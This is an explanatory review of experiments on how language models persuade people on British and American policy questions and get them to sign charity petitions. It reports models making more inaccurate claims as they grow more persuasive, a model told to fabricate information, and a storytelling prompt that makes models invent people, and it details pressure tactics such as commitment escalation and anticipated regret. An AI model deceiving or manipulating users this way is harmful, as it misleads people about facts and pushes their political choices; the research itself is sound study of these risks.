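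People whose attitudes toward candidates changed seldom changed their voting plans. Political scientist Lisa Argyle, who was not involved in the research, explains in Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* that the US chatbots made people feel warmer toward the opposing candidate without changing their view of their own candidate.

In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) removed possible causes of a model's persuasiveness one at a time. In their first experiment, 1,290 Americans each described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, and discussed it with GPT-4, which argued against it. One group talked to a version instructed to persuade without evidence or reasoning, although it still told them the theory was false. This was the only change the researchers tried that substantially reduced the model's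 effect.

The model was about as effective under the other changes, in which the researchers instructed it to inform people instead of persuading them, told participants in advance that it would try to change their minds, or presented the exchange as a debate. In a second experiment, with 903 people, a single message tailored to the participant's reasons worked about as well as a whole conversation. This differs from the Levers study's result, perhaps because participants had already explained why they believed the theory, so the message could answer them directly.

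In one group of the first experiment, the model had to keep its replies as short as possible while still being persuasive. Its replies were about half as long as usual, and Costello and colleagues found no clear loss of persuasion. However, they had chosen the group sizes to detect a halving of the effect, so they could easily have missed a smaller loss. A persuader can apparently write much less without losing most of its effect, but a reply half as long does not necessarily contain half as many claims.

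### AI against expert humans

Even if having more facts gives AI an advantage, people who argue for a living might offset it with skill. *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models* (2025) combined earlier comparisons of humans and models and found too little evidence to say that either was more persuasive overall. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues ran a harder test of both, using newer models, live conversations and selected human persuaders.

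The first three of their four studies measured attitudes. Participants rated one of ten British policy positions from 0 to 100, then exchanged messages for a median of 14 minutes with a human or an AI, without being told which. The AI persuaders were models from Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and xAI, all given the information prompt that had worked best in the Levers study.

| Human persuaders | Number | Preparation | Attitude change compared with control (points) | AI's lead (points) |
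|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random online workers | 132 | None | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 87 | About 13 practice conversations | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 19 | Issues provided 7 days ahead | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 56 | About 8 hours of paid research, practice, choice of issues | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 43 | About 8 more hours, with a coaching tool | 9.7 | 4.1 |

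The tournament began with 1,154 people, and about the top tenth went on to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. The canvassers came from a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. All the selected groups competed for prizes of up to £1,000.

The AI was more persuasive than every human group. The researchers also estimated the ability of each of the 275 human persuaders in the first two studies, and the best, a coached debater, came out 4 points below the AI's average. Among participants who initially opposed the position, 48% of those who talked with an AI ended up supporting it, compared with 24% to 34% for the human groups. Most of the AI's effect had faded when the researchers followed up months later.

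Forty-three debaters returned for two four-hour coaching sessions, meant to help them learn from the AI that had beaten them. They could talk with the AI and see its instructions. They could also reread their own conversations, each marked with how far it had changed the other person's mind, and look up what the AI would have written at any point.

The debaters adopted some of the AI's habits. Their messages became 19% longer, and they made about 1.6 more claims per conversation, an increase of 54%. But their persuasiveness rose by only 1.0 point, with a margin of error of 1.5. The AI's lead shrank from 6.0 points in the first study to 4.1 in the second. The table shows 4.6 rather than 6.0 for uncoached debaters because it uses the AI's average across all three studies.

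### Slowing the model to human speed

The debaters' replies averaged 54 words and took about 95 seconds each, while the AI wrote 294 words in under a second. To test how much length and speed mattered, the researchers made a version of the AI that wrote short messages and waited about 92 seconds before sending them.

Getting the length right was harder than it sounds, because models followed the word limit only loosely. Some wrote too much and others too little. The researchers therefore adjusted the limit every day:

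ℓ = (E − pM) / (1 − p)

Here ℓ is the new word limit, E is the target average length, M is the model's average so far, and p is the share of planned conversations already completed. If the target is 51 words and the model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of conversations, the new limit is (51 − 0.4 × 60) / 0.6, or 45 words, which would bring the overall average back to 51 by the end. In practice, the messages averaged 55 words.

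The constrained AI was 4.2 points less persuasive than the unconstrained one and no longer had a lead over the coached debaters. The estimated difference between it and the debaters was 0.0 points, with a plausible range from 1.7 points in the debaters' favour to 1.6 in the AI's. The number of turns stayed almost the same, so shorter conversations do not explain the drop in persuasion. Fact-checkable claims fell from about 37 per conversation to about 12.

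Participants' ratings also fell most on the questions about information. They rated the constrained AI about 12 points lower on a 100-point scale for the strength of its arguments and for how much they had learned. Ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment fell by a little over 6 points each. If the AI's lead came mainly from warmth or rapport, ratings for feeling understood and enjoyment should have fallen at least as much as those for information.

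### Whether the number of claims is the cause

None of these experiments randomly assigned the number of claims. The Levers study randomly assigned the prompt, so we can conclude that the information prompt caused more attitude change than the basic one. But a model told to use evidence may also write more confidently or organise its arguments better. Slowing the AI reduced the number of claims it made, but it also shortened the messages, added a wait of a minute and a half and made the partner seem more human. Any of these changes could have made the AI less persuasive.

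There is strong statistical evidence linking the number of claims a persuader makes to how persuasive they are. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues compared 13 groups of human and AI persuaders and found that the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between groups. The pattern was almost identical among the humans alone and among the versions of the AI alone. After adjusting for the number of claims, they found no clear difference in persuasiveness between humans and AI. When they considered word count and claims together, claims were more strongly associated with attitude change, so length alone is a less likely explanation.

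Their analysis used the logarithm of the number of claims, so each doubling adds about the same number of points. Going from 5 claims to 10 would help as much as going from 20 to 40. If the loss of claims explained the constrained AI's entire drop, each halving would account for about 2.6 points of it. On this curve, the 1.6 claims that the debaters gained from coaching should have added roughly 1.6 points, which is consistent with the researchers' uncertain estimate of 1.0.

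The tie between the constrained AI and the coached debaters is harder to explain. The debaters' increase of 1.6 claims per conversation, or 54%, implies that they went from about 3 to between 4 and 5. The constrained AI made about 12, so it should have been more persuasive if only the number of claims mattered. The debaters may have chosen their claims more carefully or had some other strength, such as a better sense of what was bothering the other person. Information-led human conversations also did no better than those in which persuaders reported relying on stories, values or questions, although these reports may not match what the persuaders wrote.

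Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues suggest several reasons why more claims might persuade, and accept that their data cannot decide between them.

The simplest explanation is that each claim persuades a little. The woman with the petition may become slightly more favourable when she learns how many children the limit affects, and more so when she learns what it costs a family each year. Later claims would add less as they begin to repeat what she knows. This fits earlier research, cited in the Levers study, in which new information moved people's opinions in the direction it supported, largely regardless of their starting beliefs.

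A long list may instead work because it is more likely to contain the one argument that matters to a particular person. Ten statistics about incomes might leave the woman unmoved before an eleventh, about children's health, persuades her. If so, choosing the right claim should help persuade people, which fits the gains from reward modelling. The tiny effect of personalisation seems to count against this explanation, but knowing someone's age and party may not reveal which fact would persuade them.

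People who lack the time or knowledge to assess thirty claims may also be swayed by the number itself, reasonably supposing that a position with so much support is probably right. The AI's lead over humans was 7.0 points among participants who knew less about the issue and 5.4 among those who knew more. This difference fits that explanation but doesn't rule out the others, because people who know less also have more to learn from each claim.

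An experiment could separate these explanations by comparing messages that contain many weak claims with messages that contain one strong claim, while keeping length and timing the same. If quantity works as a signal, the weak claims should persuade people who are not reading closely. If people need to hear the right argument, a single well-chosen claim should persuade them as well as a long list.

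### Arguing back less

Alternatively, people may resist an AI less than they resist another person. Tomaino (2026), in *From People to Prompts*, describes studies in which participants discussed matters of opinion, such as whether it is better to exercise in the morning or evening. The researchers told some participants that they were talking with a chatbot and others that they were talking with a person, but a language model wrote all the replies and argued against each participant's initial opinion.

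Participants who believed they were talking with an AI argued back less and changed their minds more. Psychologists call arguing back counterarguing, and people who do less of it are usually easier to persuade. In pilot studies, people rated AI as harder to persuade and saw little point in trying to change its mind. Many explained that it could not really hold an opinion or that its position was fixed in advance.

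This could explain part of the AI's advantage over expert humans. Participants did not know who their partner was, but a 294-word reply that arrived in under a second was a strong clue that it was an AI. When the researchers slowed the AI down, participants rated it 7.5 points more human-like. They may then have argued back as they would with a person, which would make the AI less persuasive even if it made all the same claims. Long, fast messages may also give people less chance to think of objections, whether they believe the writer is a human or an AI.

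Beliefs about AI cannot explain the results of the Levers study in the same way, because everyone in its persuasion groups talked with an AI and the information prompt still persuaded people more than the other prompts did. Waldron reports a study in which AI arguments reduced belief in conspiracy theories even when people thought they were talking with a human expert. Reduced counterarguing is therefore more likely to add to the effect of information than to replace it. How much it adds is unclear, because Tomaino describes the direction of the effects but not their size, and because people may defend a view on taxes or immigration more stubbornly than a preference for morning exercise.

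### Accurate and inaccurate claims

A persuader who needs many facts may run out of true ones. In the Levers study, the fact-checking model rated 81% of all claims as accurate, but accuracy generally fell as persuasiveness rose. With the information prompt, 62% of claims by the March 2025 version of GPT-4o were accurate, compared with 78% with other prompts. The same prompt lowered GPT-4.5's accuracy from 70% to 56% in one experiment and from 82% to 72% in another. The later version of GPT-4o was more persuasive than the earlier one, but its share of accurate claims was about 13 percentage points lower.

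The researchers' own training methods followed the same pattern. Reward modelling made the open-source models more persuasive and lowered the share of accurate claims by 2.2 percentage points. Supervised fine-tuning raised accuracy by 4.9 points but did not make the models clearly more persuasive.

In the most persuasive conversations, 30% of claims were inaccurate, compared with 16% in the average conversation. These conversations also contained four times as many claims, so a participant would hear roughly seven inaccurate claims instead of one, and about sixteen accurate claims instead of five. She could therefore learn more true facts and also come to believe more false claims.

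The falsehoods do not seem to make these conversations persuasive. David Rand, a senior researcher on both the Levers study and the election study, told Science News that anyone who needs enough facts is "going to run out of good ones". The Levers researchers tested whether lying helps by telling one model to use fabricated information. Its share of inaccurate claims rose by 2.5 percentage points, but it became no more persuasive. This was a weak test because the increase was small. But across all the other conditions, conversations with more false claims were also no more persuasive than others with the same total number of claims.

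Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues also found that inaccurate claims had about the same association with attitude change as accurate ones. The total number of claims accounted for 89% of the differences in persuasiveness between groups, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims alone. People who heard more inaccurate claims felt they had learned just as much. The share of false claims in a conversation was almost unrelated to whether participants thought their partner had lied or made things up (a correlation of 0.05).

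These are associations, since nobody randomly assigned participants to hear true or false claims. They still suggest that audiences don't reliably penalise a persuader for inaccurate claims. Accuracy therefore depends heavily on the choices of developers and campaigns, and it can vary with the side a model argues for. Waldron reports that in the election experiments, chatbots supporting right-leaning candidates made more inaccurate claims than those supporting left-leaning ones in all three countries.

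A conversation full of facts can therefore look like rational persuasion without meeting El-Sayed and colleagues' definition. The woman with the petition could in principle check every claim and reject the false ones, but with 37 claims in 14 minutes, she would have about 23 seconds for each, including the time to read the messages and write her replies.

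## Emotional appeals, stories and shared values

A persuader can also win people over without new information, by making them care more about a problem they already know about or by showing that a policy fits their values. Campaigners and psychologists developed several such techniques for human persuaders, and researchers have since written them into language models' system prompts. In the largest comparison so far, none changed attitudes as much as instructing the model to give facts.

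### Four strategies on one issue

*The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* included the position that the United Kingdom should lift the two-child limit. Suppose the woman with the petition thinks people should only have as many children as they can afford, and a model has instructions to change her mind. The model's lines below are invented.

An emotional appeal is meant to make her feel something about the policy. In their second petition experiment, Hackenburg and colleagues told models to arouse empathy and moral outrage with vivid images, by inviting people to take someone else's perspective and by presenting the problem as an injustice. A model might write: "Imagine a girl of seven who tells her teacher she isn't hungry, because she knows her lunchbox is empty. She never chose to be the third child." Empathy should make the woman want to help the girl, and outrage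 should make her want somebody to correct the injustice. The researchers based this prompt on earlier work on empathy and moral emotions, and on a cross-cultural meta-analysis of emotional and factual appeals by Ng, See and Cheung (2025).

Storytelling presents the problem as events that happen to someone. The prompt in the Levers study told the model to begin with a brief personal story, include specific emotional details, build in conflict and resolution, and invite the user to share similar experiences. For example, the model might write, "I was chatting online with a dad called Dan last week. He and his wife both had jobs when their third was born. Then she got ill, he cut his hours to look after her, and by spring they were skipping dinner so the kids could eat." Psychologists call absorption in a story "transportation", and the study cites Green and Brock's 2000 work on it. An absorbed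 reader is following what happens next and has less attention left for counterarguing. The woman may have a ready answer to "the limit is unfair", but there is no stated position in Dan's story for her to dispute.

The same prompt required the story to be about someone the model had recently spoken to online. A model in a new conversation has no memory of talking with anyone else, so it can follow this instruction only by inventing a person. If the woman believes Dan exists, the model has deceived her by El-Sayed and colleagues' definition, even if it describes the policy accurately.

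Moral reframing means arguing for a position by appealing to the listener's values, even if people usually hold that position for other reasons. The model had instructions to find out which values the user held, look for words about fairness, care or loyalty, and show how the policy upholds those values. It might write to the woman: "You said parents should take responsibility for their children. Many of these parents did. They had jobs and savings when their third was born, and then one of them fell ill." People tend to reject a policy that seems to come from the other side's morality. If the policy follows from a principle the woman already holds, she can accept it without giving up that principle.

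Deep canvassing is a method from door-to-door campaigning in which a canvasser asks open questions without judging the answers, and the two people usually exchange experiences from their own lives. The Levers study cites a 2016 field experiment by Broockman and Kalla in which canvassers durably reduced prejudice against transgender people. In the Levers study, the model was to ask such questions, repeat back what it had understood, and offer evidence or anecdotes only once it knew the user's main view. It might begin by asking, "What comes to mind when you think of a family with three or four children? Was money ever tight when you were growing up?" Someone who feels heard has less reason to be defensive, and a woman asked these questions may remember her own mother going without and reach a new conclusion herself. But the model has no life experiences to share in return, so half of the usual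 exchange is missing.

### How the strategies ranked

The table compares each strategy in the Levers study with the plain instruction to be as persuasive as possible. The third experiment used only commercial models, including the most persuasive ones in the study.

| Strategy | Difference from plain instruction, all experiments (points) | Third experiment only (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Information | +2.3 | +2.8 |
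| Combined strategy | +1.4 | +1.9 |
| Debate (many kinds of argument, plus rebuttals) | +1.3 | +1.2 |
| Social norms (other people already agree) | 0.0 | −0.9 |
| Storytelling | 0.0 | −0.8 |
| Moral reframing | −0.8 | −1.8 |
| Deep canvassing | −1.5 | −3.5 |

The margin of error is a little under half a point for the overall figures and about 0.9 points for the third experiment.

Storytelling conversations moved attitudes by about 8.3 points compared with the control group, and even deep canvassing moved them by nearly 7. A model with the plain instruction could also tell stories when that seemed useful. The zero difference between the storytelling and plain instructions therefore shows that requiring models to rely on stories made them no more persuasive, not that stories don't persuade.

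Moral reframing and deep canvassing were clearly less persuasive than the plain instruction. Both require the model to ask about the participant in its first messages, which leaves less time to make its case. In the third experiment, conversations under these two prompts averaged just over 2 fact-checkable claims, compared with about 22 under the information prompt.

The number of claims doesn't explain the whole ranking. In the third experiment, the social norms prompt produced about 12 claims per conversation, nearly three times as many as the plain instruction, but was slightly less persuasive. The researchers had told the model to use statistics about local support and endorsements from respected figures. Learning that many neighbours want to scrap the two-child limit may matter less to the woman than learning what the limit does.

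None of the Levers prompts relied on emotion alone, and the information prompt told the model to build a logical case instead of appealing to emotions. Hackenburg and colleagues tested a separate emotional strategy in the petition experiment. It changed attitudes less than facts about the issue did, but got more people to sign.

### Asking questions instead of arguing

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025), in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*, also tested whether people persuade themselves when a model asks the right questions. In May 2024, they ran one experiment on immigration with 1,862 Americans and another with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring their social and political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each participant's existing opinion in one of four ways:

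- a single generic message;
- a single message tailored to the participant's background and views;
- a six-turn conversation in which it argued its case directly;
- a six-turn motivational interview.

Motivational interviewing is a counselling technique in which the interviewer helps people find their own reasons to change. GPT-4 conducted these interviews and was instructed not to introduce new arguments. The control groups either read a message about board games or chatted about them.

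The researchers expected the generic message to persuade least and the motivational interview to persuade most. They based this partly on the elaboration likelihood model, an influential theory from the 1980s. Elaboration means thinking a message through, including raising questions and objections. According to the theory, elaboration should change attitudes more, and for longer, than passing impressions do. A conversation should encourage elaboration because participants have to respond.

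Contrary to the predicted order, the generic message, the tailored message and the direct conversation had similar effects, and the motivational interview was often the weakest. On immigration, it had no clear effect. The other effects were mostly between 2.5 and 4 percentage points. Participants' willingness to vote for a candidate who shared the position GPT-4 had argued for also rose by a similar amount.

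Argyle and colleagues had a model summarise the main argument of each text in one sentence, then compared the summaries. The four approaches differed in presentation but made largely the same arguments, so differences in the arguments are unlikely to explain the similar results.

Two research teams, working in different countries with different prompts, found that models persuade less when they mainly ask questions and listen. Listening may still help human canvassers, who may have hours of practice and their own experiences to share. Being listened to by a person who has come to the door may also mean more than getting the same questions from a chatbot. Argyle and colleagues suggest that interaction may work through a bond between people that their experiment did not create.

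The American experiments found that a conversation was no more persuasive than a single message, whereas in the Levers study a conversation with GPT-4o was 41% more persuasive than a message it had written. The two results may still be compatible, because the American experiments could reliably detect only differences of more than about 1.5 points. If a message moves opinion by 3 points, a 41% gain is only 1.2 points.

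Argyle and colleagues also asked participants whether they saw people on the other side as reasonable and worthy of respect. Persuasion moved participants closer to their opponents' position but mostly left this judgement unchanged. Only the two kinds of conversation about teachers improved it, perhaps because GPT-4 often argued for tolerance in those conversations.

### Tailoring to the individual

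GPT-4 wrote the tailored messages using information such as the participant's age, religion, occupation and party, which it was told not to mention openly. These messages had no clear advantage over the generic ones. The gain from personal information was also tiny in the Levers study, even though the researchers put it in the prompt, trained models on conversations that included it, and trained a reward model to pick the reply most likely to persuade a particular person.

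Tailoring can help only if different messages work best on different people. Suppose facts about children's health shift parents' opinions by 9 points and other people's by 7, while facts about the cost to the economy shift parents' opinions by 7 points and other people's by 9. If half the population are parents, sending either message to everyone shifts opinion by 8 points on average. Sending each group its better message shifts opinion by 9, a gain of 1 point. If the two messages differed by only half a point within each group, sending each group its better message would gain a quarter of a point.

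The Levers researchers take their small gain from tailoring as evidence that people differ little in which political messages persuade them. Alternatively, people may differ in ways that models cannot infer from a profile. Argyle and colleagues suggest that tailoring might work better with background information that is difficult to obtain.

Other research is more favourable to tailoring. *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations* (2026) cites four papers to support the view that personalisation often makes messages more persuasive, but also cites an experiment by Hackenburg and Margetts in which it did not. *Contextualized Counterspeech Can Be More Persuasive Than Generic Counterspeech* (2026) found an advantage for adapted replies to hostile comments. Such a reply can address what the commenter has just said, which may be more useful than knowing the commenter's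 age.

### Varying only the emotion or the story

The Levers prompts were each a paragraph long and differed in many ways. The storytelling prompt, for instance, also included instructions to ask about the user's experiences and to end on a hopeful note. Experiments that vary fewer things at a time can show more precisely what emotion or narrative contributes.

*Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?* (2025) compared versions of arguments that differed in emotional intensity but not in meaning. The arguments were in English and German, from sources that included political debates and online portals. In more than half the cases, emotional intensity did not affect how convincing people found the argument. When it did, emotion helped more often than it hurt. This suggests a modest benefit, but participants were judging arguments, and a person can find an argument more convincing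 without changing her opinion.

*Mind What You Ask For* (2025) compared prompts that were identical except that one asked for emotional arguments and the other for rational ones. The study analysed the language of the models' responses, so it is evidence about whether models change their style when told to, but not about which style persuades people.

*Human-AI Narrative Synthesis to Foster Shared Understanding in Civic Decision-Making* (2025) compared AI-written stories dominated by experiences with ones dominated by opinions. Readers of the experience-based stories reported more respect for and trust in people with different perspectives. About 39% of them suspected that an AI had written the text, but so did 28% of the control group, whose text was not AI-generated. Several participants were upset to learn that the stories were AI-written.

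Narratives can also make an issue feel less remote, as *The As-If Machine* (2026) reports for personalised "what if" scenarios about policy risks. Respecting people who disagree and feeling that a problem is close to home could both make someone easier to persuade. Neither is a change of attitude toward a policy, so these results do not contradict the Levers ranking.

People may also misjudge what persuades them. In *Beyond One-Way Influence* (2025), participants discussed debate topics with a model. They rated its personal stories as persuasive 50% of the time, more often than any other strategy. But their positions changed most often, 83% of the time, when the model encouraged them to consider real organisations or sources. The researchers identified the strategies afterwards and looked only at participants who had changed their opinion, so these percentages do not show what caused the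 change.

### Weak stories or weak storytellers

The Levers paper concludes that facts persuade more than psychological strategies, "at least as implemented by current AI". A skilled human storyteller might use stories more persuasively than the models did.

The models may have told their stories poorly. It is hard to believe a chatbot's story about a stranger it claims to have met online, and participants knew from the consent form that they might be talking with an AI. The stories may also have been too short to absorb anyone. *ARGUS* (2026) analysed arguments from ChangeMyView, an online forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. Arguments with more narrative qualities were more likely to succeed, and the strongest associations were with curiosity and suspense. Suspense takes time to build, and the Levers prompt asked for a brief story. However, these are correlations,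 and people who write suspenseful stories may also be better at arguing in other ways.

Other evidence suggests that poor storytelling is not the whole explanation. More capable models should tell better stories, but storytelling worked no better with them. It beat the plain instruction by about 0.8 points in a part of the first Levers experiment that used only the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, and trailed it by about 0.8 points in the third, which added newer and larger models. Models can also arouse emotion when told to. After the petition conversations, participants generally gave their highest rating to the effect that the model's strategy targeted.

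In the experiments of Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, people who competed against AI did no better when they relied on stories, values or listening than when they relied on facts. They reported using one of these alternatives to facts in 71% of conversations, and AI was still 6.0 points ahead of them in those conversations. This suggests that poor delivery is not the only problem with stories, since human persuaders have real experiences to draw on.

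This is weaker evidence against stories than it seems, because the persuaders chose their own approach. Those who were good with facts probably used facts, and those with a moving story probably told it, so each approach may have been used by the people best at it. People also type slowly, which limits how many facts they can give in a conversation. Stories could therefore persuade as well as a handful of facts, but less well than the dozens an AI can supply.

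A third explanation is that a story gives a model less of an advantage than it would give a human persuader. Stories are supposed to help mainly by reducing counterarguing, and Tomaino's studies suggest that people already argue back less when they believe they are talking with an AI.

An experiment could separate these explanations by having skilled human writers and models each argue for the same position, once with a story and once with facts. The four messages would be the same length, and each reader would be randomly assigned one. If models are poor storytellers, stories should do better against facts when humans write both than when models do. If stories are weaker than facts on policy questions, they should lose by a similar margin whoever writes them. Telling half the readers of each message that a person wrote it, and the other half that an AI did, would show whether the supposed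 author matters. The researchers should also measure how absorbed readers were, because a story that absorbed no one would be a poor test of the theory.

The experiment would have to be large, because it compares two differences with each other. The number of readers needed for each message is roughly:

n = (5.6σ / d)²

Here d is the smallest gap between the two differences the researchers want to detect, and σ is the standard deviation of people's final ratings after accounting for their first ones. The factor of 5.6 gives an 80% chance of detecting a gap of d with the usual 5% test. The margins of error in the third Levers experiment imply a σ of about 16 points. To detect a gap of 2 points, the researchers would need (5.6 × 16 / 2)², or about 2,000, readers per message. The total of about 8,000 is less than a fifth of the number who took part in the Levers study.

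## Getting people to sign a petition

In both petition experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, a short conversation with a language model got many more people to sign. In the first, run in September 2025 with 8,000 participants, signing was 12.8 percentage points more common after a persuasive conversation than after a neutral one. In the second, run in March 2026 with 9,950 participants and new instructions for the models, the difference was 19.7 points. The effect was concentrated among people who had supported their petition before the conversation.

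In the news article *AI Now Out-Persuades Champion Debaters and Professional Fundraisers*, Faisal (2026) reports that about 21% of people signed without persuasion and about 40% signed with it. The article covers *What have we learnt about how AI systems can influence people?* (2026), a review by the UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) of two years of its own studies. Faisal applies these rates to both experiments together, but the 19-point gap fits only the second. The pooled gap would be about 16.6 points.

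On these figures, if 100 people talk with a persuasive model and the conversation puts nobody off signing, about 21 sign as they would have anyway, about 20 sign because of the conversation, and about 59 do not sign. The model therefore persuades about a quarter of the 79 people who would not otherwise have signed.

The two experiments produced 17,950 responses from 14,779 people, so about 3,200 people took part in both. These repeat participants made up nearly a third of the second experiment's sample. The researchers had debriefed them after the first experiment, which gave them reason to suspect that a chatbot in a similar study was trying to persuade them. Random assignment spread them evenly between the persuasion and control groups, so the comparison is still fair. If their suspicion made them harder to persuade, the effect on people new to such studies would be somewhat larger.

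### The petitions

Each experiment used eight petitions, six of which appeared in both.

| Petition | Sponsor | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Stop rising child poverty by scrapping the two-child limit | Save the Children | Both |
| Make seats in parliament match how people vote | Electoral Reform Society | Both |
| End suffering for mother pigs | Compassion in World Farming | Both |
| Oppose facial recognition | Liberty | Both |
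| Lift the ban on work for people seeking asylum | Refugee Action | Both |
| Urge UK governments to protect trees | Woodland Trust | Both |
| Stop the risk of nuclear war | Campaign for Nuclear Disarmament | First |
| Stop banks fuelling the climate crisis | ActionAid | First |
| Continuing care for children with disabilities | Contact a Family | Second |
| Reduce economic inequality in the UK | The Equality Trust | Second |

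The researchers added the last two because people in Britain name their subjects among the country's most important problems. Charities and campaign groups sponsor all ten petitions. None calls for lower taxes, tougher policing or less immigration, so the experiments cannot show how many signatures a model would get for causes like those.

### The first experiment

In the first experiment, about 1,600 people had a neutral conversation, and the rest were split about equally between three kinds of persuasive conversation. In the first kind, the model gave facts about the petition, and in the second, it gave facts about the organisation behind it. In the third, the model followed a prompt drawn at random from a pool of 200, which gave the researchers a wide variety of conversations to compare. Only about 11 people got each prompt, too few to judge any single prompt. The models were GPT-4o and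 GPT-4.1 from OpenAI, Claude Sonnet 4 from Anthropic, Grok 4 from xAI and Gemini 2.5 Pro from Google.

Participants could also help the sponsor in other ways, such as donating part of their bonus, and persuasive conversations led them to donate a larger share. The researchers analysed shares because bonuses ranged from 50p to £4, so a 50p donation could be anything from an eighth of someone's bonus to all of it.

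The clicking task is weaker evidence that persuasion leads to action, because its result depended on the petition for one cause out of eight. The effect may be due to something about that cause or its supporters, and the same conversation about another cause might not increase clicks.

The researchers also let participants redirect the money they had raised to GiveWell, which recommends charities by how much good a donation is likely to do. This choice is an ambiguous measure of persuasion because a conversation about child poverty could make someone care more about helping children and therefore choose the charity she thinks will help the most.

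### Why the second experiment had a larger effect

The difference between the two effects, 12.8 and 19.7 points, is too large to be due to chance alone, because the margin of error on it is at most about 3.5 points with groups of these sizes. But the researchers changed several things between the experiments, so the cause is uncertain.

The new strategies may explain part of the larger effect on signing in the second experiment, but probably not all of it. Most of the persuasive conversations in the first experiment relied on facts, whereas the second mainly tested strategies meant to turn agreement into action. But even the model that relied on facts about the issue in the second experiment raised signing by 16.2 points, more than the average in the first.

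The models also differed between the two experiments. Both used GPT-4.1 and Grok 4, but the later one replaced older Anthropic and Google models with Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, and did not include GPT-4o. The two new petitions may also have been easier to sign. Running the old prompts on the new models, with the same petitions, would show how much each change contributed.

### Eight strategies for getting someone to act

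The second experiment compared eight strategies, each based on earlier research in psychology or politics. Suppose the woman with the child poverty petition already thinks the two-child limit should be abolished but has never signed anything about it. The model's lines below are invented.

With **issue information**, the model gives her new facts and expert findings to show that the problem is serious and urgent. It might tell her how many children the limit affects and what it costs their families each year. This strategy is close to the information prompt that changed attitudes most in the Levers study and draws on the same research on how evidence changes political opinions. For a woman who already agrees, more evidence supports a conclusion she has already reached, but it can still get her to sign if it persuades her that the problem is worse or more urgent than she thought.

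**Impact information** tells a person what her own signature would achieve. Many people who care about child poverty doubt that one more name will make a difference, and the model tries to remove that doubt. Psychologists call the belief that an act will work "efficacy", and it is one of the better predictors of who joins a protest or campaign. In experiments, Cryder, Loewenstein and Scheines (2013) found that people gave more to a charity when they read concrete details of what it did with the money, apparently because they felt their gift would have more impact. Camilleri and Larrick (2019) found that people also help more readily when they see what an act would achieve if many others did it too.

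Giving honest, concrete evidence of a petition's impact is difficult. On the UK Parliament's petition site, the government responds in writing to petitions that get 10,000 signatures, so a model can explain what each signature counts toward. A charity's petition usually has no such threshold, so a model instructed to give such evidence may exaggerate or invent it.

**Emotional activation**, described in the previous section, is meant to make her feel empathy for the children and outrage at the injustice. The researchers cite Pagano and Huo (2007), who surveyed Americans about Iraq after the 2003 invasion and found that different moral emotions went with support for different kinds of political action. A model that arouses the wrong emotion could therefore leave someone upset but no more likely to sign. Pity for a hungry child might lead the woman to donate groceries to a food bank, while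 anger at the rule gives her a reason to demand that the government change it.

**Implementation intentions** are plans that specify when, where and how a person will act, usually in the form "if this happens, I will do that". The psychologist Peter Gollwitzer developed the idea in the 1990s. In one early experiment, Gollwitzer and Brandstätter asked students to write a report on how they spent Christmas Eve and send it within two days of the holiday. About three-quarters of the students who decided in advance when and where to write it did so on time, compared with about a third of the others. The plan links the act to a cue, such as sitting down at a desk after breakfast, which then brings the act to mind without effort. A 2025 meta-analysis by Sheeran, Listrom and Gollwitzer covers 642 tests of such plans.

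A model might write to the woman: "When this chat closes, the petition will open. Put your name in first, then your email. If you're worried about spam, which address could you use instead?" The last question prepares her for an obstacle that might otherwise stop her. But plans help most when there is a delay between deciding and acting, and in this experiment the form opened within minutes, so she had little chance to forget. A fairer test of planning would ask people to sign three days later.

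**Identity labelling** means encouraging people to see themselves as the kind of person who acts on their values. The model was to strengthen this self-image in the participant, so that not signing would clash with it. It might write, "You organised the coat collection at your children's school. You don't just worry about these things, you do something."

The best-known evidence comes from Bryan and colleagues (2011), who gave Americans a questionnaire shortly before an election. Some answered questions about voting, and others answered the same questions about being a voter. Turnout was more than 10 percentage points higher in the second group, according to official records. However, the wording made no difference in a larger field experiment by Gerber and colleagues (2016). Changing a verb to a noun is a very slight treatment. A model in conversation can do more, because it can attach the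 label to something the person has done, although the label is just flattery if the person hasn't mentioned doing anything of the kind.

With **commitment escalation**, the model asks the participant to make increasingly specific commitments. It might first ask whether any child in Britain should go without meals. If the participant says no, it asks whether the government should act, then whether they would say so publicly, and finally whether they will sign today. After agreeing to the earlier steps, the participant would feel and appear inconsistent if they refused to sign.

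In the classic 1966 study, Freedman and Fraser asked Californian homeowners to put a large, ugly sign about careful driving in their front gardens. Of those asked without any preparation, 17% agreed, compared with 76% of those who had agreed two weeks earlier to display a tiny sign about safe driving. Nearly half of another group, who had earlier signed a petition, also agreed. The petition was an easy first step in that study, but it was the final request in the experiments with language models. The homeowners' early steps were also real acts, and two weeks passed before the next request. The woman's early steps were only words on a screen, and the model had about five messages to complete the whole series.

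Promises can still affect what people do. In experiments during the 2016 US election, Costa, Schaffner and Prevost found that turnout was 3.7 percentage points higher among young people who were asked to pledge to vote than among those who received ordinary reminders. That is far less than the rise in signatures, but voting takes much more effort and happened some time after the pledge.

**Anticipated regret** is the regret people expect to feel later if they fail to act. The model asks the participant to imagine it now: "Suppose the limit is still there in five years, and your neighbour has just had a third child. How will you feel about having closed this page?" Abraham and Sheeran (2003) found that people who expected to regret not exercising were more likely to carry out their intention to exercise. Later meta-analyses, mostly of studies on health, also link expected regret to behaviour.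 Much of this evidence is correlational, and people who already care about an act will expect to regret neglecting it. The strategy also seems better suited to vaccination, where people can see how failing to act harmed them, than to a petition, where they will never find out whether their missing signature mattered.

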